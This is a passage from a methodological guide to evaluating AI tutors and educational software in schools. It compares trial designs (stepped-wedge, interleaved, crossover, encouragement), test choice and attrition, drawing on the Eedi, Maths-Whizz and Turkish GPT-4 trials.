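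The design suits this trial fairly well, since waiting four months for a short guide does little harm and the question is whether teachers save time this spring. The outcomes are planning time and the quality of lesson materials, so the trial won't show whether students learn more. The weak point is that departments in the same college can easily email each other the guide. The EEF will pay each college site £100 if the teachers who have the guide don't share it, which is sensible, but compliance is hard to check. The Behavioural Insights Team also wrote the guide it is evaluating, and a waitlist doesn't address that.

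A waitlist is a worse choice for a product that is meant to help children over several years. Suppose the pupils with an AI tutor are 2 points ahead in July, the control group gets the tutor in September, and the groups are level a year later. Either the first group's gain faded or the control group caught up, and researchers cannot tell which because no group is left without the tutor.

The team can partly avoid this by promising the product to the control schools' next intake rather than to the pupils in the trial. If the trial covers Year 7, control schools get the tutor for the new Year 7 the following September, while the old control pupils move up to Year 8 without it. The schools still get the product, and researchers can test both groups again later. The letter to the control pupils' parents has to say that their children will never get the tutor.

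Waiting can also change what control schools do. A school that knows a free AI tutor is coming may put off buying another program, and a college department expecting a guide in June may not work out good prompts in February. The control group then does less than it would have without the trial, and the trial overstates the product's benefit.

The product may have changed by the time the wait ends, as the model behind the Python trial's chatbot soon did. If pupils sit the final test in June, control schools that start in September will probably do so before anyone knows whether the product works. The team should probably word its promise to the control schools as an offer that lapses if the product turns out to do harm.

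### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, all schools start without the product and switch to it at randomly assigned dates until every school has it. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019) explains that this design differs from a waitlist design because scores from after the later schools get the product also count towards the result.

The table shows a schedule for 12 schools over four terms, with invented average scores from a test at the end of each term. Ordinary teaching adds 3 points a term, which is roughly a ten-year-old's rate of progress on a test with a standard deviation of 20 points. The tool adds 2 points as soon as a school has it.

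| Schools | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50, no tool | 55, tool | 58, tool | 61, tool |
| 5 to 8 | 50, no tool | 53, no tool | 58, tool | 61, tool |
| 9 to 12 | 50, no tool | 53, no tool | 56, no tool | 61, tool |

The six averages from schools with the tool have a mean of 59, and the six from schools without it have a mean of 52. The apparent effect is therefore 7 points, or 0.35 SD, but the true effect is 2 points. The other 5 points are ordinary progress, since most of the "tool" scores come from later in the trial, when the children are older and have had more teaching. A tool that did nothing would appear to raise scores by 0.25 SD. Campbell and colleagues call this confounding by time and think it may be the design's most important limitation. It is worse for learning than for most medical outcomes, because children nearly always know more in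 July than in September.

The safest remedy is to compare schools within the same term. In term 2, the four schools with the tool average 55 and the other eight 53. In term 3, the eight schools with the tool average 58 and the other four 56. Both comparisons give the correct effect of 2 points. However, this simple analysis of a stepped wedge leaves out half of the test data, because no school has the tool in term 1 and every school has it in term 4.

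Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, call these comparisons "vertical" and contrast them with "horizontal" ones, which compare each school's scores before and after its own switch. Horizontal comparisons remove lasting differences between schools, such as a wealthy intake, but on their own they lose the protection of randomisation and mix the tool up with the passing of time. The usual analysis combines the two:

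score = the school's own level + the average for that term + the effect of the tool, if the school has it + chance

The first part needs repeated tests. With a single test, nobody could tell a strong school from a school that the tool had improved.

### Fewer schools, more tests

Repeated tests can greatly reduce the number of schools a trial needs. *Designing stepped wedge trials to evaluate physical activity interventions in schools* (Salway, House and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials of programmes to make primary pupils more active. A stepped wedge with 20 schools could detect a difference of six minutes of exercise a day, as long as more than half of the pupils in each class of 30 took part in each round of measurement. A comparable parallel trial needed 42 schools. *School-level intra-cluster correlation coefficients and autocorrelations for children's accelerometer-measured physical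 activity* compared six designs and found that the simplest parallel trial needed the most schools, between 68 and 96.

The design needs fewer schools but almost as much testing. If each of the 20 schools tests its pupils four times, that makes 80 rounds of testing, compared with 84 for 42 schools testing at the start and end of a parallel trial. It is also easier to get a child to wear an activity monitor four times a year than to take four maths tests seriously. Salway and colleagues interviewed 15 staff at nine primary schools around Bristol, who supported at most three or four rounds of measurement a year. Staff also wanted researchers to stay away in December, at the start of the school year and during national tests.

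One answer is an incomplete design, in which some schools skip some rounds of testing. Salway and colleagues chose designs of this type, giving each school one term to get the programme going. The version with the least testing for the 12 schools would test each group only in the term before and the term after its switch. Schools 1 to 4 would sit tests in terms 1 and 2, schools 5 to 8 in terms 2 and 3, and schools 9 to 12 in terms 3 and 4. This halves the testing from 48 rounds to 24 but loses some precision. Another option is to test a different random third of the pupils each term.

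A stepped wedge trial is also vulnerable to schools dropping out. All the schools have to sign up before the draw, so the team can't properly replace one that leaves. Schools due to start late may lose interest after two or three rounds of tests before they get the product.

### Effects that build up

The example assumes that the tool's full benefit arrives at once and then stays constant. This may be reasonable for free school breakfasts, which researchers have tested with a stepped wedge, but it is a poor assumption for a maths program that pupils use every week.

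Suppose instead that the tool adds 1 point for each term of use, so that schools 1 to 4 end up 3 points higher than they would have without it. If the usual analysis includes a separate level for each school and a single constant effect for the tool, it estimates 0.5 points, which is half the tool's effect after one term and a sixth of its effect after three.

The estimate is so low because the analysis uses schools that already have the tool as a comparison for schools that have just got it. In term 4, schools 9 to 12 get the tool and gain 1 extra point. Schools 1 to 8, which already had it, also gain 1 extra point that term, so getting the tool seems to have had no effect. Researchers can avoid this mistake by estimating separate effects for the first term of use, the second and so on, but this needs more schools. Every school has the tool by term 4, so the trial can never directly compare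 three terms of use with none.

A variant of the design, in which new people keep arriving and each experiences only one condition, avoids much of this. Copas, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Designing a stepped wedge trial*, distinguish it from trials that follow the same people throughout. It would suit an eight-week catch-up course that takes a new batch of pupils every term. Each batch takes the course with or without the AI tool, depending on its school's date in the schedule, and sits a test at the end. No pupil carries learning from one condition into the other, and growth over the year matters less because each batch is new. However, the trial measures only the tool's effect over eight weeks.

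If the supplier of an AI product replaces its model in term 3, schools 1 to 4 will have used both versions and schools 9 to 12 only the new one. Comparisons within each term are still fair, but comparing long with short use now also means comparing two versions of the product.

Hargreaves and colleagues think a stepped wedge is a valid choice when the main purpose is to roll something out and the roll-out has to happen in stages anyway. Randomising the order then gives better evidence than most studies without randomisation. England's national launch of AI tutoring tools could be such a case. A staggered start alone isn't a sufficient reason, because a parallel trial can stagger its start too, as Queen Mary University of London's *What is a stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial?* points out. Some teams have also struggled towards the end of a stepped wedge, when they have to support every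 school at once instead of half of them.

### Is delay fairer than denial?

Researchers cite ethics as a reason for choosing the design in roughly 40% of stepped-wedge studies. The usual argument, given by Brown and Lilford (2006) in *The stepped wedge trial design*, is that if researchers expect an intervention to do more good than harm, a parallel trial is unethical because some people never get it. In a stepped wedge, everyone has it by the end.

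Hargreaves and colleagues disagree, and there is quite a strong argument that a staggered schedule can't make an unacceptable trial acceptable. If informed people agree before the trial that the product is better than what pupils have now, and there is enough of it to go round, then schools 9 to 12 should have it in term 1. Giving it to everyone by the end doesn't justify the delay, because an ethics committee has to judge the trial by how it treats pupils from the first day. If informed people don't agree, there is equipoise, and a parallel trial is acceptable too.

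A delay is better than never getting the product, especially if it does no lasting harm, but that is a low standard for justifying it. If a school office loses a form and a child gets glasses in March instead of September, the school has let the child down even if the child's eyes are fine.

A stepped wedge also doesn't necessarily withhold the tool for less time than a parallel trial. In the schedule above, schools go without the tool for 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 school-terms. In a parallel trial of the same 12 schools over the same four terms, six schools go without it for four terms each, which is also 24. The stepped wedge shares the waiting more evenly, which some people will reasonably see as fairer, but the total is the same. A parallel trial that finished after two terms would reduce the total.

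If a tool does harm, as unrestricted GPT-4 did in the trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, a stepped-wedge trial that runs to the end will expose every pupil to it, while a parallel trial exposes half. Researchers are often surer of a benefit than they should be. A team in Damascus used a stepped-wedge trial to test communication training for hospital doctors, which seemed very likely to please women giving birth. The doctors' skills changed slightly, but the women were no more satisfied overall.

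The best reply to the critics applies to trials where scarcity, not the researchers, causes the delay. If a government can train staff in only four schools a term, drawing lots for the order is as fair as drawing lots for places with a tutor. The other good reasons for a stepped wedge are practical. For example, schools may refuse to join a parallel trial. That seems a respectable reason, but researchers should not present it as an ethical one.

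### Interleaved trials and Maths-Whizz

An interleaved trial gives every school the product from the start, but only for some year groups. The Eedi trial works this way, as does a finished trial of Maths-Whizz, adaptive practice software for children aged 5 to 13. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Maths-Whizz results from 63 English primary schools and 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 (aged 6 to 10).

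Maths-Whizz starts with a test that finds the gaps in a pupil's knowledge, then sets animated lessons, exercises and short tests to fill them. Pupils move on only when they pass. The researchers assigned each school at random to one of two patterns for the 2024–25 school year.

| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | Maths-Whizz | Control | Maths-Whizz | Control |
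| Pattern 2 | Control | Maths-Whizz | Control | Maths-Whizz |

One set of schools uses Maths-Whizz in Years 2 and 4, and the other set uses it in Years 3 and 5. Each year group with the program is compared with the same year group without it in the other set of schools. Averaging these comparisons cancels out general differences between schools. Suppose the program adds 2 points, and by chance the first set of schools is 6 points stronger in every year group. The comparison then shows +8 points in Years 2 and 4, where the stronger schools have the program, and −4 points in Years 3 and 5, where the weaker schools have it. The average is 2 points, the true effect. A parallel trial of whole schools with the same imbalance would have shown 8 points.

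Interleaving can't cancel differences that are specific to one year group, such as an unusually good Year 4 teacher. Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues assumed in the trial's protocol, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, that two-thirds of the clustering would be of this kind. Even so, they calculated that 58 schools would be enough to detect an effect of 0.11 SD, or 0.13 SD among pupils who qualify for free school meals because of low family income. They chose the number of schools so that they could detect an effect of 0.20 SD within each year group. They could pool the four year groups because the test, Star Maths, puts pupils of all ages on one scale.

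Schools also had a good financial incentive to take part. According to *Investigating the impact of the Maths-Whizz intelligent tutoring programme on maths attainment* (2024), an entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, each school paid £500, while the normal price for two year groups with 75 pupils in total would be £3,750. Pupils sat the first test in the summer of 2024, before randomisation, and the last one a year later.

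The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports that pupils in the Maths-Whizz year groups made one extra month's progress on average (0.08 SD), and those on free school meals made two (0.14 SD). If the trial was about as precise as its planners expected, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.16 SD for all pupils, and from about 0.05 to 0.23 SD for those on free school meals. The program probably helps, most likely by a modest amount. Pupils on free school meals may have benefited more than others, as Aston and colleagues conclude, but the two intervals overlap a lot and the EEF considers this result less secure.

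The registry entry records 11,883 pupils at enrolment. If the missing 1,514 left or had no usable test score, the trial lost about 13% of its pupils, slightly less than the 15% in the plan.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* puts the cost at around £22 per pupil per year, which makes even an effect of 0.08 SD look like decent value. Pupils used the program for an average of 32 minutes a week, below the recommended 45 to 60. The EEF suggests that they might gain more if they used it for longer. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because it didn't randomise how long pupils used the program, and similar hopes have been based on usage figures before.

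An earlier non-randomised study of 3,400 pupils in Mexico estimated a gain of three months of progress after seven weeks of access. The randomised trial found a much smaller gain after a whole year. The countries and ages differ, but past comparisons of randomised and non-randomised studies would lead us to expect this difference.

Primary schools suit interleaving better than secondary schools do, because a primary teacher usually has one class all year. The design excludes schools that teach maths to mixed-age classes, many of them small and rural. It is also hard to run for more than a year. If the Maths-Whizz schools had kept the same patterns in 2025–26, a child who used the program in Year 2 would have moved into a Year 3 without it, and the control group would have filled up with former users. Pupils moved between treated and control grades in a similar way during the Khanmigo trial.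 The team could instead have let the children keep the program as they moved up the school, but they planned no follow-up after the first year.

### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, everyone gets both conditions in random order. Medical researchers like this design for drugs that relieve a symptom for a few hours. Each patient serves as their own control, taking the drug in one period and a placebo in the other, with a gap between them (a "washout") to let any drug from the first period leave the body.

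In autumn 2023, Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran the best-known crossover trial of an AI tutor, with 194 undergraduates on a Harvard physics course (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024). The students had a lesson on surface tension one week and a lesson on fluid flow the next. Each student took one lesson with a custom AI tutor and the other in class, and the groups swapped after the first week. The full article, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned significantly more in less time with the AI tutor.

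The class was a demanding comparison. According to The Hechinger Report, students first worked on problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, and they got explanations only after some struggle. The tutor used the same activities and the feedback notes that Kestin had planned for the class, and it was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Dull lectures are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the trial covered only two lessons with Harvard students, so it provides little evidence on whether ten-year-olds would learn more from a chatbot over a year.

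The advantage of a crossover trial is its precision, because differences in ability between students drop out of the comparison. If students' scores on the two lessons have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs only a fifth as many students as a parallel trial with one test, so a crossover trial with 194 students is as precise as a parallel trial with 970.

In a crossover trial, a student who has understood surface tension in the first week can't learn it afresh in the second. The lessons therefore have to cover different material, as they did at Harvard and in the Nashville trial of two Khan Academy topics. The topics also have to be separate enough that learning one doesn't help much with the other.

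Even then, some of the benefit may carry over. Suppose the tutor adds 4 points to the topic a student studies with it, and also teaches a habit of checking units that adds 1 point to the next topic. In week 1, the AI group is 4 points ahead. In week 2, the groups swap, and the new AI group gains 4 points while the other group keeps its extra 1, so the gap is only 3. The average is 3.5, slightly below the true effect of 4. If the tutor had instead taught students to wait for hints, which lowered their scores on the next topic, the average would overstate the effect. The week 1 comparison has no carryover, so researchers should report it separately, but it is only as precise as an ordinary parallel trial.

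The design therefore works for comparing two ways of teaching short, separate topics. It can't measure how using a product for a year affects general maths attainment, because both groups would have had the same mixture of teaching by the end of the year.

### Randomising the invitation

Sometimes researchers can't withhold a tool because it's free and every pupil can open it on a phone. They can then use an encouragement design, which randomises a prompt to use the tool, such as a training session, a weekly reminder or a letter to parents. They compare pupils who got the prompt with pupils who didn't, whether or not they used the tool.

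Suppose 40% of pupils use a free AI tutor without a prompt and 60% use it with one. The prompted group averages 50.4 points and the other group 50. The prompt has raised use by 20 percentage points and scores by 0.4 points, so the pupils it persuaded gained about 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 points on average. This estimate applies only to pupils who use the tool only when prompted, not to the 40% who would use it anyway or the 40% who ignore the prompt.

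This calculation assumes that the prompt affects scores only by getting pupils to use the tool, and that assumption is easily violated. A weekly text message about homework may make pupils do more homework, with or without AI, and any resulting gains would be wrongly counted as the tutor's effect. Encouragement designs also need many more pupils. An effect of 0.10 SD on the persuaded pupils shrinks to 0.02 SD over the whole group, and detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many pupils, about 31,000 instead of 1,250. The design therefore makes sense only if the prompt changes behaviour a lot or is very cheap to send.

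The college Copilot trial is close to an encouragement design, since every participating teacher must already have access to Copilot and randomisation decides only who gets the guide. But the guide may change how teachers use Copilot as well as whether they use it. The trial can therefore show whether the guide saves time, but it probably can't isolate the effect of Copilot itself. The EEF's planned Year 9 maths trial is similar in some ways, since its control pupils can also use Gemini.

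### Choosing a design

| Situation | Design to consider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schools won't join unless they get the product | Waitlist | No comparison after the control group starts, unless only the next year's pupils get the product |
| A roll-out has to happen in stages anyway | Stepped wedge | Tests every term, a complicated analysis, and trouble with effects that build up |
| Year groups have separate classes and, mostly, separate teachers | Interleaved | Some contamination in secondary schools; hard to continue beyond a year |
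| The question is which of two methods teaches short, unrelated topics better | Crossover | No evidence on general attainment or long-term use |
| Everyone can already use the tool for free | Encouragement | Very large numbers of pupils, and an effect that applies only to those the prompt persuaded |
| The question is what happens after two years or more | Parallel, with money or a different program for the control schools | Recruitment is harder |

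## Choosing the test and when to give it

Researchers need an unaided test, which pupils take without the tool, to find out whether pupils have learned the topic. A pupil who gets 18 out of 20 questions right with a chatbot open may have learned the topic or may have copied the chatbot. Suppliers still like to quote the scores their software records during use, because these are free to collect and usually look good.

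### Why better practice marks are not learning

The best-known demonstration is a trial in a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

In autumn 2023, about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely matched one of the practice problems.

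The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. "GPT Base" classes also got laptops with a chat window to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT at the time. "GPT Tutor" classes got the same window, but teachers had written the correct solution and the common mistakes for every problem, and the model was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The school puts pupils into ordinary classes at random, so the classes were initially alike. The main analysis leaves out the honours classes, which the school fills differently.

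| Condition | Pupils | Average practice mark | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 320 | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 242 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 65% | 32% |

In practice, pupils using GPT Base scored an estimated 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, GPT Base pupils scored an estimated 17% lower than the control group, and GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same.

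The 17% gap is relative to a low average mark. It amounts to about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, so the harm is probably real but its size is uncertain. For GPT Tutor, the interval extends about 0.1 SD either side of zero, so the tutor may have helped or hurt a little. Nobody would have guessed from the practice marks that the effect was so close to zero.

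Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils simply copied GPT Base's answers, which would explain why it did harm. The most common message pupils sent was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's mistakes seem a less likely cause. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, ten times per problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. If pupils had studied the faulty solutions and remembered them, their marks on those questions should have fallen too.

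The result may still hold for models newer than GPT-4. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so practice marks with an unrestricted chatbot would probably be higher today. But if copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot would not remove it, because pupils would still skip the practice.

Pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done much better on the exam than they had. Company reports often include surveys asking whether an AI tutor "helped me learn", but on this evidence such surveys deserve little weight.

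The trial covered only one school and four sessions, and pupils sat each exam within minutes of practising. It can't show whether the GPT Base pupils were still behind at the end of the year, by which time they might have revised the same topics another way.

### The same pattern elsewhere

The Turkish result is one of the worse ones. The SCALE review by Fesler and colleagues, which includes it, found that pupils and students generally do better while they have an AI tool. American college students did better on maths proofs, students in Germany on an economics exam, and learners of English on an argumentative essay. An exception was another German experiment, in which students reasoned less well after doing research with a chatbot than after using an ordinary search engine.

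Results vary much more when students are tested without the tool. High school pupils in Brazil who had received AI-generated feedback on their essays later did better in a high-stakes writing exam. American college students who revised for a maths exam with automated feedback and a tutoring chatbot did no better than others. Among studies of learning to program, a couple of laboratory experiments found no effect, and a field study found that studying with a general chatbot led to worse results. The Brazilian pupils may have done better partly because they wrote their essays themselves before the software commented on them, though one study of essays isn't enough to confirm this. The SCALE team's November update found similarly mixed results.

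Final course grades are a less clear measure than exams of what students can do unaided, because they normally combine exams with coursework, for which students may have had help from AI. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at an American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and students' participation on the course's online system by 0.90 SD. The fall in grades is more striking because help from AI on coursework would be expected to raise them.

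### Running an unaided test

Both groups should take an unaided test on paper or in a locked-down browser, with phones out of reach and the same time limit. The supervisor should be someone who doesn't know which classes had the product, because a teacher who wants the new software to succeed may give those classes a little more help with a question. If that isn't possible, supervisors should at least read from the same script in every room.

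Pupils also need a reason to try. In the Turkish trial, both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' final grades. Pupils will put less effort into a test that doesn't count, particularly teenagers who have already sat one for the researchers in September. If effort falls equally in both groups, this adds noise but doesn't bias the comparison. However, a control group that feels it missed out may try less hard than the treatment group, which would bias the comparison.

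A computer can mark multiple-choice questions, but people marking longer answers and essays should not know which group a pupil was in. Bastani and colleagues hired graduate students from engineering and mathematics departments to mark with a rubric that teachers had designed, and hid the trial groups from them. They also gave each marker classes from more than one condition. If a strict marker had marked only the GPT Base classes, the lower marks would have looked like an effect of GPT-4.

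Blind marking can fail if the answers reveal which group a pupil was in. For example, an essay by a pupil who has used a chatbot for a term may contain recognisable phrases. Having two people mark each script reduces careless errors but doesn't solve this problem, since both can recognise the phrases. Researchers can at least check for it by asking the markers to guess each pupil's group and seeing whether they do better than chance.

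### Who writes the test

A test compares two groups fairly only if both have had the chance to learn what is on it. Suppose a program teaches Year 7 a unit on probability while the control classes do geometry. The program's pupils will score much higher on a probability test, but this shows only that children know more about probability when they are taught it. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call such a test "treatment-inherent" and a test of content that both groups study equally "treatment-independent". At the time, the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, averaged results from both kinds. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a rival review site, left out the treatment-inherent results.

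Leaving them out of the headline figure seems right. Including them would mislead schools that don't want to teach probability earlier about how much the software adds, and schools that do want to don't need a trial to know that it's possible.

Tests can also favour a product in less obvious ways. A developer who writes the test will naturally ask about what the product teaches, with similar wording and diagrams and on a similar screen, even without intending to cheat. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin reviewed 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes and sorted the tests by who had made them and how much they covered. According to a summary in the research digest EdCentral, effects were consistently and substantially larger on tests made by the researchers or the developer than on independent ones.

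### Narrow tests and broad tests

Independent tests are also often broader, and this alone can shrink an effect. In another invented example, an AI tutor raises pupils' marks on fractions questions by 10 points out of 100. On a test of fractions alone, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 0.40 SD. On a test of the whole year's maths, with a tenth of the questions on fractions and a standard deviation of 20 points, the same pupils gain 1 point, an effect of 0.05 SD.

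Both effect sizes come from the same children and the same learning, but 0.40 is large by Kraft's standard and 0.05 is barely medium. Detecting an effect of 0.05 also takes 64 times as many pupils as detecting one of 0.40. A short trial can easily miss a real gain if it uses a broad test. A narrow test can make a product seem to have greatly improved pupils' maths when it has taught them one chapter.

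It is usually best to use both a broad test and a narrower one, and to say in advance which is the main outcome. For a product that a school would use all year, the main outcome should be an independent test of the whole subject, because that is what the school cares about. The narrower test helps explain the result. Teachers with no connection to the supplier should write this narrower test from the curriculum, covering topics that both groups studied, and the supplier should not see the questions beforehand.

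If the product raises scores on the narrow test but not the broad one, it may teach its own topics well and still make no noticeable difference to pupils' maths overall. If it raises neither, there is much less reason to hope that a longer trial would show a benefit.

### Two trials of Eedi's tutor

Eedi's trials with Google DeepMind show how much this matters. The trials, run a year apart, tested much the same kind of AI tutor, with a human checking every message.

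In the 2025 trial, pupils in Years 9 and 10 worked through short units of multiple-choice questions on Eedi. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned each pupil to hints or tutoring, and then each tutoring session to a human working alone or to the AI under supervision. After the help, the pupil immediately tried the same question again, then had up to two tries at a new question on the same topic if necessary, and later went on to the next unit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the success rates at each stage.

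| Outcome | Supervised AI | Human tutor | Written hint | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 93% | 91% | 65% | 33% |
| Got any question right after the help | 95% | 95% | 87% | 67% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 66% | 61% | 56% | 25% |

The first row is close to meaningless as a measure of learning, because a pupil who has just spent several minutes discussing a question should be able to pick the right option. The gap between tutoring and hints is 26 to 28 points in that row, but only 5 to 10 on the next unit. The last row is the most useful, because the pupil has to answer a question on a different topic without help. However, the test still comes soon after the tutoring, and it uses Eedi's own questions on a topic that builds directly on the previous one.

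The AI's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on that measure attracted a lot of attention, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Because random assignment was repeated for every session, most tutored pupils would have had both kinds of tutor, so a test at the end of term could not have compared the two.

The team fixed both problems in the second trial. Each pupil stayed in one group throughout, and the main outcome was Star Maths, a test made by another company. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's registry entry, lists four groups: Eedi's standard videos and practice, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, and a supervised AI tutor that also had information about the pupil's past work and misconceptions. Pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten schools used the platform for one lesson a week, usually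 30 to 35 minutes, for ten weeks.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that after getting a question wrong, pupils with any kind of tutor answered a similar follow-up question correctly 56% to 58% of the time, against 43% for those with the standard help. AI and human tutors did about equally well, and the extra information about pupils made little difference. On Star Maths, pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those without a tutor, and pupils with a human tutor scored slightly lower.

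A company that reported only the follow-up questions could truthfully say that its tutor raised success rates by around a third, but someone who looked only at Star Maths would conclude that the tutor had no effect.

Tutored pupils covered less material in more depth, which could explain both results. Eedi thinks this is why the human-tutored group fell slightly behind. Pupils see the follow-up questions only after they have just been helped with a mistake, so these questions measure the benefit of depth. They don't measure the effect of the exercises pupils didn't reach while chatting to a tutor, but a broad test does. If this is right, tutoring improves pupils' understanding of the material they cover but reduces how much they cover, and on Star Maths the two effects roughly cancel out.

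Another possible explanation is that ten weeks was too short for a test like Star Maths. Maths-Whizz, with similar weekly use, took a whole year to raise scores on the same test by 0.08 SD. At that rate, the gain after ten weeks would be around 0.02 SD, and the measured difference could be smaller still for the Eedi tutors because the control group was also using Eedi. A trial of this size could not detect such a small effect. The flat result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on general maths, but weak evidence against a small one that might add up over time.

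The registry entry includes another measure that might have helped to separate these explanations. Pupils were to take up to two quizzes during the term, each with eight questions on whatever their own teacher had set in the previous four weeks. A quiz like that is a good compromise between a question about the mistake a pupil made a minute ago and a test of several years of maths.

### How many pupils were in the 2026 trial?

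The published pupil numbers for the second trial differ. The registry entry lists a planned 1,200 pupils: 225 with the standard help, 375 in each of the two AI groups and 225 with human tutors. *Launched*, Eedi's announcement, reports that the trial began with 1,525 pupils. The results cover 1,179, of whom 916 took Star Maths both before and after.

Eedi probably expected around 1,500 pupils when it did the registered power calculation, and 1,200 may have been the number it thought it could count on. By that calculation, the trial had a 58.6% chance of detecting a 0.10 SD difference between the two AI groups, and a 99.2% chance of detecting 0.20 SD, if baseline scores and other data explained half of the variation. Both percentages match groups of about 475, which is what 1,525 pupils would give if the team kept the registered proportions. With 375 pupils in each group, the chance of detecting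 0.10 SD would be only about 49%.

The drop from 1,525 to 1,179 could have an innocent cause. For example, the larger figure may include children in the classes that signed up who never gave consent or never logged in. But the difference affects how far to trust the result, because the trial lost 22% of its pupils before the final test if 1,179 were randomised, and 40% if 1,525 were.

The comparison schools care about most, between an AI tutor and the standard help, was less precise than the registered figures would imply, because Eedi planned the trial around the difference between its two AI tutors. If all four groups lost pupils at the same rate, about 570 pupils with an AI tutor and 170 with the standard help sat both tests. The margin of error on the difference between them would then be about 0.12 SD either way, and the trial would have had only a 37% chance of detecting a true effect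 of 0.10 SD.

On Star Maths, girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better than girls without one, while tutored boys did worse than other boys, especially with human tutors. The researchers suggest that some boys may be put off by being pulled into a conversation after every mistake, which could feel like a signal of failure. That is plausible, but if half the pupils were boys, only about 85 boys were in the group without a tutor. With a group that small and no clear overall effect, the difference is a reason to plan a proper test in the next trial, but not yet a reason for a school to give tutors only to girls.

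### How long to wait

Tests straight after a lesson partly measure what pupils will remember only briefly. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, for example, a quarter of the advantage of studying with AI disappeared within a week. It would be better to test pupils at least a few weeks after they last studied the topic, as the planned English biology trial will, and keep the immediate test as a secondary outcome. With a later test, however, more pupils will be absent or have changed schools, and control classes may have covered the topic again.

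The best argument for letting pupils use a product for longer before testing them is a trial of Eedi's ordinary platform, without the AI tutor. Pupils answer diagnostic questions on the platform, and teachers see which misconceptions lie behind the wrong answers. Eedi commissioned the trial from WhatWorked Education, a British research organisation led by Wayne Harrison and Steve Higgins, which did all the analysis. The trial began in autumn 2023 with about 3,450 Year 7 pupils in 20 schools, and most of the control schools were already using another maths platform.

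After six months there was no clear difference between the groups. The gain was 0.17 SD after a year, just short of statistical significance, then 0.46 SD after 18 months and 0.30 SD after two years. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* concludes that a six-month trial would have found no effect. Teachers may need a year to work a platform into their lessons, and there is a good case for running any trial of a classroom product for at least a full school year.

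However, only nine schools, with 1,192 pupils, were left at the end. According to Eedi, 81% of the control schools and 62.5% of the Eedi schools had dropped out since the original draw. Those percentages fit a draw of 32 schools, 16 in each group, which would leave six schools with Eedi and only three without. With three control schools, one weak maths department could produce a good part of a 0.30 SD gap. An outside analysis found that the remaining groups were still balanced at baseline, which is reassuring, but it can't show whether the schools that stayed would have improved at the same rate without Eedi. The rise from nothing to 0.30 SD may therefore partly reflect a change in which schools were taking the test.

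Eedi also reports larger gains for pupils who answered more questions. It estimates a gain of 0.48 SD for those who completed at least 240 questions (60% of the Eedi group) and 0.84 SD for those who completed at least 400 (39%). But these figures come from scaling up the overall effect of 0.30 SD to the pupils who reached each threshold. Dividing 0.30 by 60% gives 0.50, and dividing it by 39% gives 0.77, which is close to what Eedi found. Because fewer pupils reach a higher threshold, the estimate would rise with the threshold even if the extra questions did nothing.

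Eedi paid for the trial, which also matters. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, found that evaluations carried out or commissioned by developers produced substantially larger average effects than independent ones. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) includes their evidence that better programs did not fully explain the difference. Eedi reduced the risk of an inflated result by using a standardised test from another organisation, publishing its plan in advance and leaving the analysis to outsiders.

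Eedi also published a second, year-long trial, which found a smaller effect. It randomised classes within schools that had not been using digital maths platforms. The effect was 0.10 SD and not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.24). Eedi blames the way schools used the product, since 66% of teachers set it only as homework and many were sceptical of classroom technology. Some teachers who taught both Eedi and control classes also put little effort into the Eedi ones.

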